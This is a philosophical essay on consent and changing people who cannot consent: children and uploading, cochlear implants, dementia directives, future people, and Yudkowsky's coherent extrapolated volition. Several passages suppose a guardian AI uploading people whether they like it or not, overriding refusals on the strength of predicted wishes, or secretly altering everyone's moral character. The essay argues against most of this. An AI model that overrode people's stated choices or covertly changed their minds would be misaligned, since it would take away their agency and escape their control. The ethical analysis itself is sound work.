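Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a right to an open future. He thought some of a child's rights are like adult freedoms that somebody must hold in trust until she can use them, and that other people can violate these rights before then. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) repeats his example of cutting off a child's legs, which violates her right to walk later. It also explains his image of a trustee, who protects the child's rights partly from her parents and partly from the child herself. Feinberg wanted courts to send children into adult life with as many opportunities as possible.

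Mina can probably still upload at eighteen if technicians wait, but she can never be a biological adult if they upload her now. An AI following Feinberg would therefore make her wait, even if she and both her parents were eager to go ahead.

Claudia Mills objected to the idea of a child's right to an open future, arguing that nobody can count options neutrally and that keeping many open may stop a child from pursuing any in depth. A future concert violinist, for example, usually has to start before she can weigh the alternatives. *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* reports considerable dispute about how, if at all, genetic interventions would threaten this right.

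Feinberg also saw that parents help to create the adult whose choices they are supposed to protect, so they can't just ask what that adult will want. He suggested following the child's natural tendencies. This works for a girl who would rather draw than play football. But if her parents can edit her tendency to draw, the AI can't use it to judge the edit.

### Someone else's project

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) objects to parents designing their children, even when the design is good. He thinks a doctor treating an embryo must regard it as a "second person" whose consent matters. Parents may assume that their child would agree to the removal of a terrible disease. Metapsychology's review of the book explains that they can't assume she would agree to an enhancement, because a rational person might refuse it. If they go ahead anyway, they treat her as an object. She may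 grow up seeing herself as partly somebody else's project, and Habermas thinks the state should prevent this.

Parents have always shaped their children, but Habermas distinguishes teaching a daughter from choosing her genes. She can argue with what her parents taught her and eventually reject it, which she can't do with a gene.

Habermas's critics doubt that genes fix a life so firmly, and the review accuses him of misunderstanding how genes work. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, tries to explain why the fear of treating children as objects resonates with so many people, but argues that the objection fails. An unmodified child didn't choose her genes either. Habermas's supporters can answer that nobody else chose them for her. This answer seems stronger when parents select a docile temperament than when they select resistance to flu.

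Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* points out that his argument doesn't apply to people who modify their own genes. An AI could therefore combine his argument with the consent test by letting adults enhance themselves and allowing only therapy for children. The AI would then have to define therapy, which requires some idea of a healthy human.

### When waiting closes options

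Parents of deaf children already face this problem. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the hearing nerve. It works best for children born deaf if they get it when very young.

*Hearing Parents' Voices* sets out the case for giving deaf children implants early. It cites research that links profound hearing loss with mental illness, isolation and unemployment, and a study in which, after ten years, implanted children heard and spoke about as well as hearing children. It also repeats an argument by Freiman, who imagines two schools that are equal except that one prepares children better for college and work. Freiman thinks that parents who chose the worse school would be doing wrong, and that parents have the same kind of duty to improve their child's life in other ways.

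*Entering the World of Sounds*, a case report by an implant user, describes more variable results, at least in reading. But it also reports that profound deafness in early childhood severely restricts spoken language, and that deaf children tend to fall further behind in reading as they grow older. A girl who waits until eighteen to decide for herself will have lost much of the benefit the implant could have given her at age one.

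Many Deaf people deny that deafness needs repair. They have their own languages and culture, and some of the harms that doctors attribute to deafness may come from how hearing people treat them. Over 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, who often know little about that culture when they decide about cochlear implants. *Bioethics and medical/legal considerations on cochlear implants in children* recommends that consent forms describe the cultural effects as well as the medical risks. It also warns that Deaf culture could disappear. No single family would have chosen that outcome, and the children would have had no say in it.

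Parents can avoid part of the conflict by choosing an implant and also teaching their child to sign. Destructive uploading can't be combined with its alternative in this way, and Mina may miss other changes by waiting. Suppose people can learn to merge smoothly with other minds only before they turn seven, much as they pick up an accent. Mina could still consent to a merger at eighteen, but she would be too old to benefit much, so the AI would have largely decided for her by making her wait.

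### Earlier wishes and a contented patient

With dementia, the person who could consent existed earlier, before the illness took that ability away. The best-known argument about this concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991. She read mystery novels by jumping from page to page, and seemed to him one of the happiest people he had ever met. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she had once she developed dementia.

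Dworkin thought they should let Margo die. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life as a whole has gone as the person thinks it should. Margo can still enjoy things, but only her earlier self could form a view about her whole life, so in his view her earlier decision stands.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people don't think of their lives as stories with a proper ending. They take things as they come, and might adapt to dementia as they have to everything else. People who sign such documents also know little about what dementia will be like for them. And if a person survives only through continuity of memory and character, as Parfit's work suggests, too little of either may remain for the signer to have authority over the patient. Dresser would protect the woman as she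 is now.

Dutch courts decided a real case of this kind. In 2016, a doctor performed euthanasia on a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had asked for it in writing while she was well. By then she gave inconsistent answers about whether she wanted to die. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and when she stood up during the procedure, her family held her down. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the use of written requests in such cases the next year.

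Suppose Ruth, at sixty, asks the AI to upload her if she ever develops dementia, because an upload's memory can be repaired. At seventy-five she has dementia, but she is content and pulls away from the scanner. Dworkin's argument favours going ahead. It may be stronger here than in Margo's case, because the repaired Ruth could say whether she was glad. But the AI would produce that approval by overriding the only Ruth who exists, and it should respect a refusal even from somebody who doesn't fully understand. If Ruth had instead signed a refusal and now smiled and nodded at the scanner, the AI should still honour the signed refusal, because nodding is weak evidence that she has changed her mind.

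WHO advises people with a new diagnosis to write down their preferences and choose people they trust to help with decisions. That is sensible for Ruth too, since her sister could notice things nobody foresaw when Ruth signed.

### People who do not exist yet

Nobody can consent to being created, because a child cannot be asked before she exists, and after that her answer comes too late to matter. If a lack of consent made an act impermissible, every birth would be impermissible.

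Some philosophers think creating a person is a moral risk. In a 1999 essay, Seana Shiffrin imagined a rich man who can share his wealth with an island only by dropping gold from a plane. He takes care, but one block breaks somebody's arm. The injured man may be glad overall to have the gold, yet the donor seems to have wronged him. A rescuer may break someone's arm to save his life, but the donor was only giving people an extra benefit. Shiffrin argued that parents resemble the donor, because creating a child doesn't rescue her from any danger. She concluded that having children is harder to justify than people suppose, but not that it is always wrong.

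Future people are also an immediate problem for the recursive rule, which covers changed versions of people but not their babies. If its starting date had been five years before the United Nations' 2024 count, the rule would have left out all 647 million children under five. After about 120 years, it would count nobody born in the ordinary way.

The rule therefore needs a third part, under which a child of someone who counts also counts.

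This rule works for ordinary babies, but someone has to define "child". If a child is anyone born from a human body, the children of uploads don't count. If a child is any mind that a person deliberately makes, every AI that a programmer builds might count, and a society of machines could replace humanity without breaking the rule. Ana could also make a million new minds that adore her and vote as she tells them.

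One answer is to require the maker to give the new mind an open future, an idea borrowed from Feinberg. Ana's admirers would not meet this requirement because they could never come to disagree with her. The AI should still protect them from harm, but it shouldn't treat them as evidence that humanity is continuing. The requirement amounts to a small end-state test for each new generation. The rule seems to need such a test because a newborn has no earlier choice for the AI to examine.

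### What people would want if they knew more

All these cases invite the same general answer, hypothetical consent, in which the AI works out what people would have decided if they can't decide themselves. The broadest such proposal is coherent extrapolated volition. It belongs to a family of approaches that EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Armstrong, a critic of coherent extrapolated volition, imagined values drifting towards the destruction of all life.

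In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky then proposes that an AI should work out what people would want if they could also think faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act only where enough of the resulting wishes agree.

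He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. At a long distance, the present person would not understand the wish. Oskar's case might need only a short extrapolation, because the AI can start from a fifty-year-old's values. Mina would first have to become an adult, and which adult she became would depend on how the AI imagined her childhood.

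A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so Yudkowsky fears that an AI that extrapolated only the infant's own mind would produce something very powerful that never grew into a normal person. He would instead let humanity's extrapolated wishes decide how infants should develop. That may be wise, but it does not rest on the infant's consent, even hypothetically.

The more serious objection concerns people who have already given their answer. Yudkowsky accepts that between friends, the decision is Fred's if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too fond of interfering with one another. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it anyway, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. His list of things about the distant future that might horrify people today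 also includes the possibility that everybody is "uploaded whether they like it or not".

A questioner in the same essay says that this could coerce individuals, and Yudkowsky agrees. He argues that starting with humanity's collective wishes would still allow every decision to return to individuals later, whereas an AI that began with fixed individual rights could never correct its programmers' mistakes about those rights. He proposes requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he doubts whether that rule belongs in the initial design. As a further safeguard, a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome and have the power to stop the whole project. LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, reserves the proposal for developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

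Dworkin, criticizing a different theory, wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Hypothetical consent has the same weakness. The fact that a wiser Bruno would agree may be good evidence of what would serve Bruno, but if the actual Bruno refuses, nobody has agreed.

Prediction errors make overriding people even harder to defend. Suppose a billion people refuse to upload, and 10% of them would accept if they were fully informed. An AI that predicts each person's informed answer with 95% accuracy will correctly pick out 95 million of these people, but it will also wrongly pick out 45 million of the other 900 million. If it uploads everyone it picked, about a third of them would have refused even with perfect information. An AI that uses its predictions only for people like Oskar will still make mistakes, but it won't contradict anyone's stated choice.

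### Improving people for everyone's sake

Proposals to change people who can consent but might refuse pose a harder test. In 2008, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that science is making it easier for small groups to kill enormous numbers of people, while human morality has hardly improved. If safe treatments that make people more moral are developed, they wrote, there are strong reasons to make them obligatory, like education or fluoride in drinking water, because the people who most need them are the least likely to ask for them.

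Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, would release a deadly plague if they could. If the treatment is voluntary and only 10% of them take it, 7,200 remain dangerous. Making it compulsory would reduce that number to 80 if it works on 99% of them, but 80 may still be too many if one person is enough to start the plague.

Rueda notes that moral enhancement might mainly benefit people other than the person who receives it. A parent or doctor who chooses for Mina is supposed to act for her sake, so none of the usual substitutes for consent fits a treatment meant to make her safer for others. The closest comparison is quarantine, but quarantine restricts people without changing what they care about.

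Parker Crutchfield took the argument further in 2019, arguing that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it should also be secret. He saw such enhancement as a matter of public health, and claimed that a covert programme would do better than an open one by the standards of liberty, equality and even autonomy. An open programme would probably have to punish or restrain people who refused. A secret one would avoid this only because nobody would have a chance to refuse, just as the islanders had none when their neighbour drugged their water.

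The philosopher John Harris objected in 2011 to making people unable to do wrong. He thought that being good has little value without the freedom to be bad, and that people can improve morally by reasoning better. Persson and Savulescu replied with a thought experiment about a "God Machine" that reads everybody's thoughts. It intervenes only when someone decides to do something terrible, such as commit murder, and changes the decision without the person noticing. They accepted that this removes some freedom but thought the loss could be worth it. People could also agree beforehand to be connected, which would make the machine more like a Ulysses contract.

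A guardian AI could become such a machine, and its instruction to keep humanity alive would give it a reason to. Someone who thinks consent matters only as a means to survival might accept this plan. For anyone who uses consent to decide whether humanity has survived, it is self-defeating. Under the strict version of the recursive rule, if an AI secretly changed everyone's character, nobody would count toward humanity's survival, although everyone would still be alive. The looser version would let the AI go on protecting them but would still count the treatment as eight billion wrongs. An AI can prevent a plague in other ways, such as guarding the laboratories and stopping the attacker. It should have to show that these have failed before anyone discusses changing people's minds without asking them.

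### What the AI should do by default

The AI needs a policy for people who have given no valid answer. Each of the obvious candidates has a cost.

| Default | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Change no one who has not agreed | Oskar dies, and children miss treatments that only work early |
| Allow therapy but no enhancement | Somebody must define healthy functioning, which Deaf people and doctors dispute |
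| Let the family decide | Children depend on their parents' judgement, and on whichever AI advised the parents |
| Do whatever is best for the person | The AI's view of a good life decides everything |
| Do what the person would want if they knew more | Guesses are unreliable, and for infants there may be nothing to guess |
| Preserve the person and wait | Preservation may fail, and the person loses the years in between |

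"Change no one who has not agreed" is the easiest rule to check and the hardest to abuse, since no AI could use it to justify secretly improving humanity. Read literally, though, it forbids vaccinating babies. Its supporters would have to exempt ordinary medicine, and they would then need the second row's definition of health, at least in unusual cases.

The defaults also differ in which mistakes can be corrected later. If the AI wrongly makes Mina wait, she can usually change herself when she is older, but if it wrongly uploads her, nobody can restore her brain. That supports the first default for healthy children, but not for Oskar, whose death would also be permanent, or for a deaf infant in the years when she could most easily learn to speak. For them, the AI could consult the family and choose whichever treatment leaves the most options open, unless there is evidence that the person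 would have refused.

Even for healthy children, the first default causes problems if the adults around them change. Suppose both of Mina's parents upload. The AI can keep her biological until she is eighteen, but she will grow up with parents who can't pick her up and who may think a thousand times faster than she does. If every adult on Earth uploaded, about 2.4 billion children would have no biological adult to look after them. To protect the children from a change they didn't choose, the AI might have to ask some of the adults to delay uploading as well.
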